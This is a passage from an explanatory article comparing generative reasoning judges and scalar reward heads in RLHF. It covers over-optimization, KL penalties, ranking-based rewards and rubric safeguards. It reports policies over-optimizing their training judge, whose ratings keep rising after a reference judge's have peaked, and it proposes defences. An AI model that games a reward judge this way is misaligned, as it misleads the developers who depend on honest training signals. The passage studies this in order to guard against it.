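The evidence on this is mixed. When the judges had no extra training, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked higher (542 against 476), even though the reference judge was answer-only. The second judge in the 80-pair check was also answer-only but showed no clear preference for the answer-only judge's policies. So a shared format alone can't be enough to make a judge favor a policy. A direct test would be to rate the same policies with two reference judges, one of each format, and to collect human ratings.

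The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging probably matters less, because Liu and colleagues got the same pattern with both. It is still unclear how much the task and the policy-training algorithm matter, because no experiment changed only one of them.

The Kullback-Leibler penalty didn't solve the problem in either study. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights with their 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, and the policy over-optimized every time. In the story experiments, weakening the penalty raised the reference judge's best rating of the policy from 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$.

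### Scalar heads in the same role

Neither study includes a scalar model with a Bradley-Terry head, the older design, so they compare only two kinds of generative judge. Wang and colleagues did include one in *RRC*, where the reasoning judge lost most of its advantage in policy training, as measured on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following.

They blame the way verdicts were converted to rewards. The reward was the probability that a new answer beats the policy's own most likely answer. Once the judge has written a rationale, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better answer and a far better one both get a reward of about 1. The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which isn't the same as how much better the answer is. A scalar head has neither problem, because its training directly produces a graded score.

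Their remedy uses the judge only to rank answers. An answer's reward is the number of comparisons it wins, either against the policy's other answers or against a few fixed answers called anchors. Several votes decide each comparison, and when the results form a cycle, a program looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes to 0, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. The ranking A, B, C contradicts four votes, fewer than any other, so the program overrules C's narrow win over A.

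With ranking instead of probabilities, the policy's score rose from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions. Both methods use generative judges, so these gains don't measure a generative judge's advantage over a scalar head. The direct comparison between the two kinds of reward model used only one small backbone and one automatic test, and it doesn't show which kind a policy over-optimizes sooner.

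### Use by developers

NVIDIA considered both generative judges and scalar heads, and chose scalar heads for policy training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, its generative judges were more accurate, but a single judgment took more than 100 times as much compute, and voting multiplied the compute further. The team concluded that generative judges were therefore much less practical for RLHF and recommended them for small evaluations. It trained its policies with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers to the same prompt. Every answer needs a score, so the compute for judging grows quickly.

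Other developers have used reasoning judges where they are needed more. Liu and colleagues point to deliberative alignment, a 2024 method from OpenAI that uses reasoning models as judges in safety training. *R-Align* comes from researchers at StepFun, a Chinese developer, and Tsinghua University. Its main safeguard is the check on the judge's reasons. Like the Meta study, it is a research experiment and doesn't show how the company trains its released models.

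*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes safeguards for a judge that fills in a form with one score per criterion. Several leading models first grade each training answer independently, and the judge learns from the median score on each criterion. If three models give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the target is 0.8, so one outlying score has little influence. Where a program can check a criterion, the judge must also extract the relevant value from the answer, and the program compares it with a stored value. The judge receives a further reward for formatting the form correctly. It scores a policy only after this training.

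Scoring each criterion separately gives the judge more guidance than a single verdict does, and makes a lucky guess less likely to earn full reward. But the method doesn't supervise the judge's free-form reasoning, so the judge could still reach a correct score for a bad reason.

Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on answers written to mislead them, updating prompts and criteria as the policy changes, and combining several judges. Combining judges may not help if they share a weakness, as two judges from the same company did in their GPT-4.1 result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the finished policy with human judgments not used in training, adversarial prompts and safety tests. In the story-writing experiments, the training judge's ratings kept rising long after the reference judge's had peaked, so a developer needs an outside measure of this kind to know when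 to stop training.
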